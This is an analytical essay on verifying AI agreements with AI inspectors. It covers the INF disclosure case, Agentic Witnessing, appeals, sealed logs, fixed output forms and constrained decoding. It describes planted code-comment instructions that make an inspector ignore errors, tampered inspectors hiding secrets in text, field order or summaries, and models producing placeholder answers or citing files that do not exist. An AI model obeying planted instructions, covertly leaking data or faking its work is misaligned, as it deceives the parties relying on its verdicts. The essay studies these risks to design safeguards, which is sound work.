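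The Diplomat (2018) suggested that the United States had probably kept quiet to protect its sources and methods. Proving the charge meant showing that missiles fired from two different launchers were the same model. That would presumably take advanced techniques such as intercepting telemetry, the data a missile transmits during a test.

In late November 2018, Coats was preparing to brief NATO officials in Brussels (AFP, *US intel chief to brief NATO on US withdrawal from INF treaty*, 2018), and his office published an explanation of Russia's missile tests at about the same time. Russia had first tested the missile to more than 500 kilometers from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed, and then to less than 500 kilometers from a mobile launcher. US intelligence found that both sets of tests used the same missile. Carnegie Endowment analysts summarized the conclusion that Russia had a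 ground-launched missile with a forbidden range.

Neither set of tests would have proved the violation by itself. According to The Diplomat, Russia had probably counted on this for plausible deniability, since it had never fired the missile to a banned range from a mobile launcher. The case against Russia depended on the connection between the two sets of tests, which the word "violation" could not convey.

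*Standoff Over INF Treaty Enters New Phase As U.S. Reveals Details* (Eckel, 2018) reported that the disclosure came as American officials were trying to win more support from European allies. DW's *Russia's controversial 9M729 missile system* (2018) reported that the United States had also recently shared intelligence about the missile with NATO. On December 4, NATO's foreign ministers formally declared Russia in "material breach" of the treaty. But at the same meeting, Germany and other allies pressed the United States to give diplomacy a last chance before withdrawing, according to Reuters' *U.S. Issues 60-Day Ultimatum for Russia to Comply With Nuclear Treaty* (2018). The United States gave Russia 60 days to comply. Russia continued to deny the charge, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

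In August of that year, the State Department published a compliance report with more background on the violation. A shorter version in April had caused controversy in Congress, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Raises Treaty Compliance Concerns*. So the government had to satisfy readers at home as well as abroad.

The timing fits the case for written reasons, since the allies made their formal declaration within days of the disclosure. But President Trump had threatened in October to withdraw from the treaty, which gave the allies another reason to show unity. They also received intelligence privately, and it's hard to know whether that or the public explanation persuaded them. In any case, giving reasons helped Washington with its allies but did not visibly change Moscow's position.

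The comparison with an AI inspector is also weak because Washington was guarding its own sources and could choose to give some of them up. An inspector's report would expose the secrets of the accused, who has good reason to object whether guilty or innocent. An innocent company might still publish some of its files to clear its name, but it would be giving up secrets because the inspector made a mistake.

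### The disclosure dilemma

The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson studied situations like Washington's in *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019). A state often has intelligence about another state's violation and wants to reveal it, but doing so could expose how it collected the information. Carnegie and Carson argue that an international organization can ease the dilemma if it can receive the evidence in confidence, analyze it and act on it without sharing it widely.

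They tested this on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog. They assembled new data on when states had disclosed intelligence to the agency and analyzed all known cases of nuclear proliferation. After the agency became better at protecting intelligence, states shared more of it, and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell.

The study used historical records, so other changes in world politics may explain part of the fall. The increase in sharing is closer to what the theory directly predicts. Carnegie and Carson also see a drawback to their solution, because the states that supply the intelligence gain subtle influence over the organization, and everyone else is less able to check its work.

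Their results support giving an inspector's reasons to somebody, but don't show that everyone should get them. A trusted body could read an AI inspector's full report and tell the public only the conclusion. But it would be hard to find a body that both the United States and China would trust with an account of how their best models are trained. The IAEA study covers states that volunteered evidence about other states, and a state may be much less willing to let an organization hold evidence about itself.

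### Auditors bound by contract

A supporter of fixed verdicts can object that current AI audits depend on a human auditor whom the company has reason to trust. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes a policy that assigns information to six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed. Only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. If METR broke its promises, the company could cut off its access or sue it, and other developers would hear about the breach.

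Brundage and colleagues make the same comparison with other industries, where companies routinely show sensitive information to financial auditors and potential buyers under controlled terms. All of these arrangements work because the parties live under laws that can punish a breach. A nondisclosure agreement would give a state little protection against a rival state, because no court could compel the rival to compensate it for a stolen training recipe. The rival may even order its own auditors to hand over what they learned, and they could hardly refuse.

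Inspections are also easier to leave today than they might be under a treaty. In METR's pilot, any company could withdraw partway through for any reason. If a treaty let states withdraw from an inspection as soon as it went badly, it would catch only careless states.

The objection is largely right about the present audits. They are good evidence that evaluators find things worth explaining, but little evidence about whether rival states would allow inspectors to release explanations. Supporters of reports can reply that a contract matters mainly because human auditors can't forget what they read. If the parties erased an AI inspector after its work, they would need to control only its report. Brundage and colleagues already suggest using AI to summarize or analyze material too sensitive to share directly with auditors.

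This reply only partly solves the problem, because a language model would still be explaining the inspected party's most valuable files to a rival. The inspected party could read each report before its release and object to any secrets stated openly, but it couldn't expect to spot secrets covertly encoded in the text.

### Whether a bare verdict can support enforcement

Supporters of reports also have an argument that doesn't depend on trusting anyone. An inspection deters cheating only if a finding has consequences, and other people may refuse to act on a finding they cannot assess. The accused will deny it, as Russia did. Allies who would have to join in sanctions would then have to choose between a government's denial and a one-word verdict from an AI. A judge hearing a company's appeal against a fine would ask what the company had done.

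The chance that a violation has consequences is roughly the chance that the inspector catches it multiplied by the chance that others act on the finding. Suppose a company opens all its files because it was promised fixed verdicts, so the inspector catches 90% of violations, but allies act on only 20% of unexplained verdicts. Then 18% of violations have consequences. Now suppose the company holds back some files because the inspector will write a report, so the inspector catches only 50% of violations, but allies act on 60% of reasoned findings. Then 30% of violations have consequences, even though the inspector catches far fewer of them.

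These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. In this example, reasons make allies three times as likely to act, while losing access cuts detection by a factor of only 1.8. If reasons raised the chance of action from 50% to 60%, verdicts would clearly be better. The argument also depends on the assumption that readers are better at judging a finding, or at least more confident in their judgment, when someone explains it to them. Researchers have tested this assumption in experiments.

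How much persuasion it takes to enforce an agreement depends on who has to act. If the United States and China each promised not to use a certain training method, either could respond to a violation by using the method itself, without asking its allies or a court. Only its own leaders would need convincing. But those leaders would be ending an agreement with a nuclear-armed rival, and they would have to consider whether the inspector had misread a borderline case or been tampered with. Before acting, they would probably want to know at least what kind of violation it was and what evidence the inspector had found.

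An explanation would be much less necessary for a routine "compliant" verdict. If an inspector finds violations in 5% of its inspections, requiring a report every time would expose the inspected party's secrets in 19 reports of no violation for every one that might be used to enforce the agreement.

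## The case for a verdict now and reasons only in a dispute

Under staged disclosure, the AI inspector writes down its full reasons at every inspection, but the inspecting party receives only a verdict. The reasons stay sealed unless somebody contests the verdict.

Having the reasons in writing before any dispute starts also helps. Once the two sides exchange a hash of the sealed text, neither can rewrite the reasons to suit its argument.

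How well this protects the inspected party depends on who can unseal the reasons. If the inspecting party can unseal them whenever it disputes a verdict, a tampered inspector can leak a whole report by making one false accusation. If only the inspected party can unseal them, its secrets are safe, but it can also withhold the evidence against it.

### How Agentic Witnessing works

Rowstron's Agentic Witnessing is the most complete design of this kind, and it gives the key to the inspected party.

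The inspected party first signs a ticket that contains a random number for the session, the time, and limits on how many questions it will answer (e.g. 40) and how many file requests the inspector may make per question (e.g. 50). It then starts the inspector in a secure enclave, and the enclave's chip signs a statement tying the inspector's code to that ticket.

Next, the inspected company commits to its files by hashing each one, hashing the list of hashes and signing the result. If it later hands over a file that doesn't match the list, the inspector aborts the session, so the company can't swap a file once it sees what the inspector is looking for.

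The inspecting party uses its own AI agent to ask the questions. This agent breaks a broad question into short ones, choosing each based on the answers so far. The inspector lists, searches and reads the company's files, then answers "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", and never gives the questioning agent a reason.

Each of the inspector's requests, and each reply it gets, goes into a hash chain. The first link, H₀, is a hash of the ticket combined with the file list's hash. Each later link is Hᵢ = hash(Hᵢ₋₁, qᵢ, aᵢ), where qᵢ is the inspector's latest request and aᵢ is the company's reply. Altering one character of an early reply would change every link after it. The inspector and the company each keep a copy of the chain, sign it as they go and check that the copies agree.

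When the inspector reaches an answer, it sends the answer and the latest link to the company to sign. By signing, the company accepts that it showed this evidence and that the inspector reached this conclusion. The inspector then signs too, and the inspecting party receives the result as a certificate.

At the end of the session, the inspector writes a log of the questions, everything it read, what it decided and why. It encrypts the log so that only the inspected company can read it, and gives a copy to each side. Rowstron expects the company to open its copy if it has to show what the inspector saw and how it reasoned, for example in court.

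Rowstron tested the protocol with two formal tools, TLA+ and Tamarin, which search a model of a protocol for any sequence of steps that breaks a stated rule. The tests confirmed that a company can't disown a record it has signed, but they don't show whether the inspector's answers are right.

The accused company sees each answer before signing it, so it could refuse to sign a damaging one and blame a lost connection. The inspecting party would notice that the certificate was missing, but it wouldn't know why.

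Planted instructions are a more serious problem. A company could hide an instruction to ignore errors in a code comment, and Rowstron accepts that this may work, since the inspector has to read the files. The deterrent is that the comment must be in the files before the audit starts and ends up in the signed record. But the readable record of a successful attack is in a log that only the attacker can decrypt. A court could order a company to decrypt it but could not compel a rival state to do so, and after a clean verdict nobody would have a particular reason to ask. The questioning agent can ask whether the files contain planted instructions, but the answer would come from the same model that had just followed them.

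### The 80-bit limit

A session of forty answers, each with four possible values, carries at most 80 bits whatever questions the agent asks, because there are only 4⁴⁰ = 2⁸⁰ possible sequences of answers.

Rowstron concludes that nobody could extract a 256-bit key or a model's weights this way. That is true of one session, but four sessions could carry 320 bits, enough for the key. The bit budget therefore has to cover all sessions held while the secret needs protecting. Even one session can carry far more than the two bits needed to answer the quarterly question about written reasoning. In Rowstron's experiment, audits used between 23 and 54 short questions, and seven of the 21 audits used more than 40. The longest had a capacity of 108 bits.

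The limit also does not cover the sealed log, which the inspecting party holds in encrypted form. Encryption usually hides a text's content but not its length, and if a log can have any length up to a million characters, the length alone can carry almost 20 bits. Padding every log to the same size would prevent that. A stolen key would be much worse, because the thief could read every log the inspecting party had stored. Cankaya's system rules this out by keeping all confidential data, even encrypted data, on the inspected party's site. Agentic Witnessing could do the same if the company kept the log and handed over only its hash, but the company could then destroy the log as well as refuse to open it.

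### Twenty-one codebases and five questions

Rowstron's test on the 21 published papers treated their public code as if it were private. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview did the reasoning. The five broad questions were:

- Does the code implement what the paper describes?
- Is there good evidence that the paper's results came from this code?
- Does the code seem complete, and is there evidence that somebody tested it?
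- Would an average programmer call it production quality or a good prototype?
- Does it implement all its cryptography correctly?

Each audit took 20 to 85 minutes. Of the 42 answers to the first two questions, 37 were "yes", as one would expect of published work. Rowstron looked into the other five and judged them correct. For instance, the paper on a system called FwdLLM describes an Android version at length, but its public code contained no software for phones.

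Another of the five shows why an accused party might want reasons. The questioning agent found no good evidence that the results of a paper on Sarathi-Serve came from the paper's code, because a folder of experiment scripts was missing. Its explanation also said that the paper names a separate version of the code for reproducing the results, which appeared to differ from the version under inspection. A bare "no" would have looked like an accusation that the researchers had invented their results, but with the explanation they could have answered it in a sentence.

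Rowstron then ran every audit again with a paper chosen at random from a different project. This time all 42 answers to the first two questions were "no", so the system doesn't approve everything. But this was an easy test, because a company hiding a forbidden penalty would submit code that matched its own account in all but a few lines.

Better evidence came by accident while Rowstron was writing the paper. An early draft described limits on questions and file requests that the software didn't yet have. When the system audited that draft against its own code, it answered that the code only partially implemented the paper and named the missing limit on questions. This kind of discrepancy is much closer to what an inspector would have to notice, but it is only one case.

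### How often the answers changed

The last three questions concern only the code, so changing the paper shouldn't affect their answers. But a count from the published results shows that 18 of these 63 answers (29%) changed between the two runs. Rowstron's figure of less than 20% is right only if the total also includes the 42 answers to the first two questions.

| Question about the code | Answers that changed, out of 21 |
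| --- | --- |
| Complete and tested? | 6 |
| Production quality or prototype? | 4 |
| Cryptography correct? | 8 |

Only six of the 21 codebases got the same three answers both times. Rowstron found that the changed answers were mostly close calls, and suggests reporting a probability for each possible answer. Close calls better explain changes on the question about production quality than on the one about cryptography, which sounds the most factual of the three but had the most changed answers. Five of the eight changed cryptography answers switched between "yes" and "no", and the other three changed to "not applicable".

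Some of the variation probably came from the questioning agent, which can choose a different series of short questions each time. A treaty with a fixed question would avoid that variation. The remaining variation would still matter a lot in a dispute, because people mostly dispute close calls and the obvious way to settle one is to run the inspection again. If every answer had a 29% chance of changing, a guilty company that got three reruns would have a 64% chance of getting at least one different answer. The parties would need to decide beforehand how many times to run a disputed inspection and how to combine the results.

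### Reasons that the code did not support

As a check, Rowstron gave the same questions to Gemini CLI, a Google coding tool, with full access to the code, the papers and the earlier verdicts. Rowstron instructed the tool to form its own answers before comparing them with those verdicts. It agreed with all 42 answers to the first two questions and reported problems with 11 of the other 63 answers.

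In three of those 11 cases, the one-word answers matched and only the reasons were wrong. For a project called bpftime, both systems answered that the code seemed complete and tested, but the questioning agent described the project as mainly Python and missed its tests, which were in C++. For NanoFlow, the agent cited build outputs and logs that the tool couldn't find. For ALPS, it cited a folder of tests that didn't exist.

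In the other eight cases, the answers themselves differed. The questioning agent had reported insecure custom cryptography in bpftime, but the tool found correct use of a standard library. The agent had reported similar flaws in FwdLLM, but the tool found no custom cryptography there. Three more disagreements were about StreamBox. The agent had called its code complete, but the tool reported that the source files were empty shells.

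The design is probably the cause. The questioning agent never saw the code, so it constructed plausible explanations from its own questions and a series of one-word answers. One explanation mentions a file that is "likely requirements.txt or setup.py", because the agent had learned only that some such file existed. The inspector had read the files, but its reasons were in the sealed log and weren't part of the comparison.

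People who receive bare verdicts would probably also fill in reasons of their own, which is a good argument for preserving the inspector's actual reasons. Rowstron's advice to read the full verdict rather than rely on the final word is also weaker here, because the full verdict in this system is the questioning agent's reconstruction.

### What the experiment left out

Rowstron emulated the enclave and its signed statements because the test computer's processor lacked the necessary security features. The check on the answers was also weak, since Gemini CLI used a model from the same family as the inspector and could miss the same errors. It also had access to the earlier verdicts, and a person had to steer it when it tried to load more text than the model could hold. Rowstron did not verify every statement by hand.

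In the prototype, the inspected party chooses which outside model the inspector uses and supplies the account for it. That is harmless among researchers, but in a real inspection it would let the inspected party choose the model that judges it. The parties would have to name the model in the agreement, as the signed plans in *Auditor in a box* do.

The researchers behind the 21 projects in the experiment weren't trying to cheat, either. They had published their code for others to read and had no reason to plant instructions or hide files. But a company under inspection could leave a whole folder off its list. The hash chain would then prove that the remaining files didn't change during the audit, but it wouldn't reveal a forbidden penalty in the missing folder.

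In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose putting recording devices on every data cable between an AI data center and the outside world. Devices like these would commit a company to its records before anyone knew what a dispute would be about, so it couldn't quietly leave out the part that turned out to matter.

### Appeals that keep the reasons sealed

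A dispute can be settled without anyone reading the report. In the appeals process Rinberg describes in *Auditor in a box*, the accused answers a verdict by obtaining another verdict. The idea is that if an accusation is false, some fact must show that it is false, and the accused has a strong reason to find it.

The accused has a limited time to respond. It can propose a minimal correction to the data, such as fixing a typing error that triggered the flag, and the inspector then runs again. Or it can propose a second question whose answer would clear it. In one of Rinberg's examples, the inspector has flagged a mention of a public figure, and the answer to a second question shows that the name is an internal product name. Either kind of appeal runs inside the enclave under instructions that both parties have signed.

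After a verdict of "violation", the company that penalized its model for long reasoning could use a second question to ask the inspector whether any reward depended on something in the written reasoning other than its length. If the answer is "no", the inspecting party learns the most important fact about the case from two more bits.

The dispute process would not settle whether the rule covers length, because that question can't be answered from facts in the company's files. Rinberg thinks the process could resolve "basically any dispute", which seems too optimistic for disputes about what a rule means. The process would also fail an innocent company that had lost the logs it needed to clear itself.

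The accuser has to agree that the second question is fair, so it could block a question that would clear the accused. The parties could avoid most such deadlocks by signing a list of appeal questions along with the original agreement.

Corrections to the data are riskier than second questions, because a guilty company would also like to edit its code until the alarm stops. An AI inspector's answers can vary from run to run, so an alarm may stop for reasons unrelated to the edit. A sensible precaution would be to rerun the inspection several times on the original data too, and to accept the correction only if the alarm persists in the original and disappears in the edited version.

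A company told only "violation" may not know what to appeal. Rowstron's sealed log would solve this problem, because the company could read the log privately and then propose the question that addresses the inspector's mistake. The two designs would therefore work better together.

### The appeals log

A dishonest company could file one appeal after another, with slightly different edits, until something got past the inspector. Rinberg would discourage this by recording every appeal and its outcome in a public log that nobody can erase. The log would show many rejected appeals from a company searching for a loophole, and an occasional successful correction from an honest one.

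For each successful appeal, a language model inside the enclave adds a summary of a few words, such as "Corrected a misspelled name." These summaries bring back free text. Five words are about seven tokens, and at 17 bits per token they could carry up to 119 bits, more than a year of weekly verdicts. The same design can limit an ordinary run to a single bit. A tampered model could raise a false alarm, let the company win its appeal and put a message in the summary. The log is public, so competitors could read the message too.

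The parties could fix this by having the model choose from a standard list of phrases. Each choice from a list of sixteen would convey at most four bits, and sixteen phrases would probably cover most corrections. Even then, the number and timing of appeals would reveal something about how often the company's work resembles a violation.

### Malfunction or cheating

Rinberg argues that a good appeals process lets the parties make the inspector more sensitive, since the accused can clear up the extra false alarms, though too many would still be a problem. Cankaya points out that a failed check doesn't show why it failed. The inspected party may have cheated, a cosmic ray may have flipped a bit in memory, or the software may have misjudged an unusual case.

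In Cankaya's system, the response to a failed check depends on how it failed. If the inspecting party picks a recorded hash and the company can't produce the matching data, the company has failed, whatever its excuse. If the data matches but re-running the computation gives a different result, the company may have described the job falsely or the equipment may have malfunctioned, so the parties investigate. They also investigate if the independent computers produce different results from each other.

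Cankaya wants the parties to agree on a series of steps, each disclosing more than the last, that reliably ends with a finding of either technical error or malice. The draft doesn't specify the steps. Cankaya treats the content of an investigation as partly a political question and asks readers how a procedure could satisfy both sides.

For the quarterly question about written reasoning, the steps might look like this:

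| Step | What the inspecting party receives | Capacity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Routine inspection | One of four verdicts | 2 bits |
| Appeal | One of four answers to a second question | 2 bits |
| Short explanation | The form with five fields | 10 bits |
| Pointer to the evidence | The hash of one computing job out of a million | 20 bits |
| Full disclosure | A 500-word report | About 11,400 bits |

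The pointer, Cankaya's suggestion for disputes, reveals little because the inspecting party already has all the hashes and learns only which one matters. The steps before the last add up to 34 bits, so it makes sense to try them all before anyone opens the report.

When the draft appeared on the forum LessWrong as *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, readers doubted that any such procedure could work if an AI inspector raised the alarms. Cankaya argues that deterrence works because a state that wants to cheat secretly can't risk being caught even once. One commenter replied that this holds only if an alarm means cheating. If false alarms are common, a cheater can make its actions look like the usual errors and wait for the inspecting party to get used to dismissing alarms. The commenter added that the rate of false alarms limits what any procedure can establish, no matter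 who runs it.

Suppose an inspector examines 1,000 training runs a quarter and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent ones. A single real violation would then be one of about eleven alarms. It would stand out if appeals quickly cleared the other ten, but not if most appeals ended without a clear answer. False alarms do weaken deterrence, as the commenter says, but the damage depends mainly on how many of them the parties can resolve.

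Cankaya notes that checking a model against an approved list is unambiguous, while deciding whether a model's outputs are evidence of a forbidden use takes judgment. When judgment is needed, the inspector's written reasons could be the quickest way to tell an error from a violation. If the inspector confused two variables with similar names, a programmer who was allowed to read the log could see that in minutes.

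### Who holds the key

In Agentic Witnessing, only the inspected party can let anyone read the log, and it would seldom want to. A company that cheated and got a clean verdict would keep the log closed. So would a company that was rightly accused, because the log would strengthen the case against it. A wrongly accused company's log would contain the inspector's mistaken argument that it is guilty, along with passages from its private files. That company would gain from opening the log only if the mistake were obvious to an outsider, and a second question might clear it while revealing far less.

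The inspecting party could treat a company's refusal to open its log as proof of guilt only if every innocent company opened its own. But an innocent company with valuable secrets may prefer to live with the accusation. Suppose that 80 of every 100 "violation" verdicts are correct, that no guilty company opens its log and that half of the innocent ones do. Then 90 logs stay closed, and 80 of those belong to guilty companies, so a refusal raises the probability of guilt only from 80% to 89%.

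An agreement could instead treat a refusal as an admission, just as Cankaya treats missing data as a failure. This would make the sealed reasons effective against a guilty company. But a tampered inspector could then accuse an innocent company and force it to choose between a penalty and handing over the report. The 80-bit limit would no longer protect the company, because the report could carry more than a hundred times as much information. Allowing the inspecting party only one forced opening a year would limit the loss to one report a year, but one report can hold the forty most valuable training settings.

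The parties could give the key to a neutral body, or split it among five judges so that any three could open a report. Either arrangement would bring back the problems of human memory and of finding people both states trust.

The key could also stay inside the enclave. In Rinberg's proposal for monitoring customers' chats, the enclave creates the decryption key and locks it to one approved program on one particular chip, so neither party ever holds it. The same arrangement could protect an inspector's reasons. In a dispute, the approved program would read the sealed report and answer short questions about it, such as whether the finding was based only on a length penalty or whether the inspector relied on a document rather than code. The parties could learn much about the reasons without anyone reading the report.

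An AI system would still have to interpret the report, and one that had misread the code might misread its own log too. The parties would also depend on the chip. If it failed, the reasons would be lost, so whichever side expected to lose the dispute would have a motive to sabotage it. Two rival states would also have to find a chip that both trusted. For companies under the same government, a court could order the accused company to open its log and punish it for refusing, so Rowstron's simpler arrangement may be good enough.

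## How much a fixed form can say, and how the format is enforced

A form, such as the ten-bit one for the offending training run, is the middle option between a one-word verdict and a written report. Programmers call the description of such a form, with its lists of permitted values, an output schema. If a form could convey the reasons an inspecting party most needs in a few bits, the case for written reports would be much weaker.

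### A form that carries 12.5 bits

Suppose the two sides split their ban on training against written reasoning into twelve clauses. One clause forbids penalties for what the reasoning says, another forbids penalties for its length, a third forbids rewriting the reasoning in training examples, and so on. The inspector could then fill in these five fields:

| Field | Permitted values | Number | Bits |
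| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verdict | Compliant; violation; unsure; error | 4 | 2.0 |
| Rule concerned | Clauses 1 to 12 | 12 | 3.6 |
| Severity | Minor; moderate; serious | 3 | 1.6 |
| Type of evidence | Reward code; other code; settings files; logs; training data; model outputs; internal documents; missing records | 8 | 3.0 |
| Confidence | Below 60%; 60–80%; 80–90%; 90–95%; above 95% | 5 | 2.3 |

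The lists allow 4 × 12 × 3 × 8 × 5 = 5,760 different forms, so one form carries at most 12.5 bits. At one form per quarter, a tampered inspector would need almost 13 years to leak the list of forty training settings.

With those bits, the inspecting party learns some of what a bare verdict leaves out. For the company that penalized only the length of its model's reasoning, the inspector would enter "violation", the clause on length, "minor", "reward code" and "above 95%". If the inspector reached "compliant" despite a nine-day gap in the logs, it could enter "missing records". But the form doesn't identify the training run, and it gives no argument a skeptical reader could check.

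The parties can trim the form a little by having the program at the exit set the clause and the severity to fixed values when the verdict is "compliant", since neither means anything in that case. That leaves 40 possible "compliant" forms instead of 1,440. To use the rest of the capacity, a tampered inspector would have to report a problem, which the company would then look into.

Doubling the length of a list adds one bit, so the parties could double all five lists and still have a form of only 17.5 bits. A form can carry much more if it has a field whose values nobody has listed.

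### Small additions that undo the limit

Form designers often add a comment box. A box of 200 characters, each chosen from 95 letters, digits and symbols, can carry about 1,300 bits. That is a hundred times as much as the five fields together, and enough to hold the whole list of training settings twice. If the box accepts any character in Unicode, the international standard that covers most of the world's scripts, it can carry about 4,000 bits. A reader would notice gibberish, but even a comment that reads normally could hide some 30 to 70 bits at the rates Pang and Bai measured.

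Other additions look more harmless:

| Change to the form | Capacity of the new element | Calculation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A comment of 200 characters | About 1,300 bits | 200 × log₂ 95 |
| A probability to four decimals | 13.3 bits | log₂ 10,001 |
| Five fields in any order | 6.9 bits | log₂ (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) |
| Ten different findings in any order | 21.8 bits | log₂ of 3,628,800 orders |

A probability given to four decimal places has 10,001 possible values, so it can carry more information than the entire original form. Most of that capacity is useless to an honest reader, because nobody would act differently on 0.9312 than on 0.9367. A tampered inspector could therefore use the last two digits to send a 6.6-bit message. The five confidence bands give the inspecting party nearly all the information it could use.

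*AuditLock* (2026) studies audits of artificial data made from confidential records. In its simulations with 200 hidden labels, 120 exact numerical answers were enough to recover every label in every trial. *AuditLock* concludes that limiting the number of questions isn't enough, because how much an audit reveals depends on the precision of the answers times their number. Rounding the answers reduces how much is revealed.

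The order of a form's fields can carry hidden information because many programs ignore it. In JSON, the most common text format for passing forms between programs, two forms with the same fields in a different order count as equal. JSON also ignores spaces and line breaks between fields, and lets a program write any letter as a numeric code. Each of these choices can carry a hidden bit, and a person viewing the form on a screen would see no difference.

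### How constrained decoding works

An AI inspector doesn't naturally produce forms. It is a language model that writes one token at a time, and it may start an answer with "After reviewing the files" when the form calls for "violation". Constrained decoding prevents this by blocking every next token that would break the format. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Constraining*, describe the usual method as a loop:

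1. Before the model starts, the software turns the output schema into a grammar, the rules for which texts count as valid forms. For a simple form, this can be a finite-state machine, which is a map of the positions in the form with a list of what may come next at each.
2. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary.
3. The software looks up the current position and marks every token as allowed or forbidden. These marks are called the mask.
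4. The software sets the probability of each forbidden token to zero and divides the others by their sum, so that they add up to 100% again. This is renormalizing.
5. The software picks one token at random according to the new probabilities, which is sampling. It adds the token to the text, moves to the next position and goes back to step 2 until the form is complete.

In this invented example, the form has three tokens: a verdict, a severity and an end marker. The model happens to assign "error" zero probability.

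| Token | The model's own probabilities | Total for allowed tokens | After masking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | "The" 50%, "violation" 30%, "compliant" 15%, "unsure" 5% | 50% | "violation" 60%, "compliant" 30%, "unsure" 10% |
| Second, after "violation" | "minor" 48%, "moderate" 24%, "serious" 8%, "because" 20% | 80% | "minor" 60%, "moderate" 30%, "serious" 10% |
| Third, after "minor" | "and" 75%, end marker 25% | 25% | End marker 100% |

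Without the mask, the model would write exactly "violation", "minor" and the end marker with a probability of 0.30 × 0.48 × 0.25, or 3.6%. With the mask, the probability is 0.60 × 0.60 × 1, or 36%. Dividing 3.6% by the product of the three totals in the middle column (0.50 × 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.1) also gives 36%.

*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) uses this division to prove that the mask cannot make a correct answer less likely. The totals are never more than 100%, so dividing by them never lowers the probability. The proof assumes that the prompt and the model's prior reasoning stay the same, and that the form allows the correct answer. Part of the gain comes from scoring, because the proof counts a right answer in the wrong format as wrong, even one that a human reader would understand, such as "The company broke the rule".

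The mask can also raise the probability of a wrong answer, and by more. Suppose the model has found a problem in one run, so after "compliant" it would write "except" nine times in ten and "none", for the severity, only once in ten. Without the mask, the model is almost ten times as likely to write "violation, minor" (14.4%) as "compliant, none" (1.5%). But the form doesn't allow "except", so the mask turns every "compliant" into "compliant, none". The probabilities become 36% for "violation, minor" and 30% for "compliant, none", which makes the violation only 1.2 times as likely.

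*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) explains that the mask has this weakness because it checks only the next token and ignores how the sentence was likely to continue. Correcting for this exactly is usually intractable because there are too many possible texts. With only 5,760 possible forms, however, the model could compute the probability of each complete form, and the software could use those probabilities to choose one.

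### Why a filter should follow the mask

The mask is part of the software that runs the model, so it protects the inspected party only if nobody has altered that software. Someone who controls the software can switch the mask off, or keep it on and add a secret message after the form. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) lists unreported changes to this software among the ways to cheat in monitored computing. It also shows that an outsider with the right records can recompute a model's output exactly, even on a different type of Nvidia chip. Recomputing the output would expose an altered mask, but only after the secret message had been sent.

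An enclave's fingerprint check would reveal the change before the run, but both sides would still have to understand the software they approved, and software that runs a large model is long and changes often. It's much easier to rely on the short program at the exit for secrecy.

Such a filter should rewrite the form instead of just checking it and passing it on, because a valid form may still contain a message in its spacing or field order. The filter looks up each of the five values in the agreed lists and discards the original text. It then writes a new message with each value's position in its list, such as 2-02-1-1-5, always in the same order and with the same number of digits. If any value is missing or unknown, the filter sends one fixed "error" message without guessing what the inspector meant. The inspector can therefore communicate only through its choice among the 5,760 forms.

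Shumailov and colleagues likewise suggest transforming a model's output as well as filtering it. One published method for doing this, RFC Editor's *RFC 8785*, defines a single standard way to write any JSON form, with strict rules for values and a fixed order for fields. Applying it would remove the 6.9 bits that field order can carry, but would leave the contents of a comment box unchanged.

Governments already use similar equipment to connect secret networks to less secret ones. *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019), a guide from the Australian Signals Directorate, an electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, lists fixed-format messages between government and military systems as a typical use. It advises blocking all data except what fits predefined rules. For more complex data, the guide says such equipment can reduce the capacity for hidden messages but is unlikely to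 eliminate it, because there are practically unlimited ways to hide one. It adds that a list of forbidden words won't stop a deliberate leak.

The filter protects the company's secrets even if the mask fails, while the mask makes an honest inspector less likely to waste an inspection by submitting a badly formatted form. Neither checks whether a verdict of "violation" is correct.

### What a fixed format costs in accuracy

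Having to fill in a fixed form might make an inspector worse at its job. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) found that strict formats could hurt models on problems that need reasoning but could help with classification. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, for example, did significantly better at choosing a medical diagnosis when it had to answer in JSON. dottxt, a company that makes software for constrained decoding, published a rebuttal the same year, and critics have since argued that the comparison was unfair because the free and constrained models worked under different conditions.

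Later experiments separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. Lee and colleagues gave six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters problems in mathematics, science and logic, and asked for answers in JSON and three other formats. On average, asking for the format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points, while the mask that enforced it lowered accuracy by 1.6 points. Three newer closed models lost almost no accuracy when they were only asked for a format.

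One of those three, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano, nevertheless lost 59 points of accuracy on mathematics when the software enforced a format called XML. It wrote placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" in the space for the answer and never did the calculation. A placeholder is easy to spot, but if an inspector skips its work and the form accepts only four verdicts, the result will look like any other verdict. *The Constraint Tax* (2026), a study of small models, calls this kind of failure "wrong answer, valid schema".

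*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about the mask. Asking for JSON changed the accuracy of three open models by between −5.7 and +3.4 points. Enforcing JSON with the mask lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, about 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B. The average in *The Format Tax* may hide differences this large between models, so it would be unwise to infer from it that a particular inspector will stay accurate under the mask.

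A demanding form can also make a model less accurate. In Fan (2026), *Capacity, Not Format*, models had to solve competition mathematics while filling in a long JSON form with fields for the known values, the approach and each step. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89% with or without the form, but the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5% with it. Equally detailed instructions in ordinary prose lowered Haiku's score only to 80.7%, so most of the drop came from the form.

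Haiku 4.5 was also one of the newer models that lost nothing in the experiments by Lee and colleagues, where the JSON form was much simpler. The length of Fan's form probably explains most of the difference, because Haiku often reached its token limit before it had finished. *Inference for Reasoning Models* describes a similar problem, in which an early score for Qwen was implausibly low because the model's thinking had been cut off. But the token limit can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o-mini lost 28 points in Fan's test even when its limit was four times as high and it never reached it.

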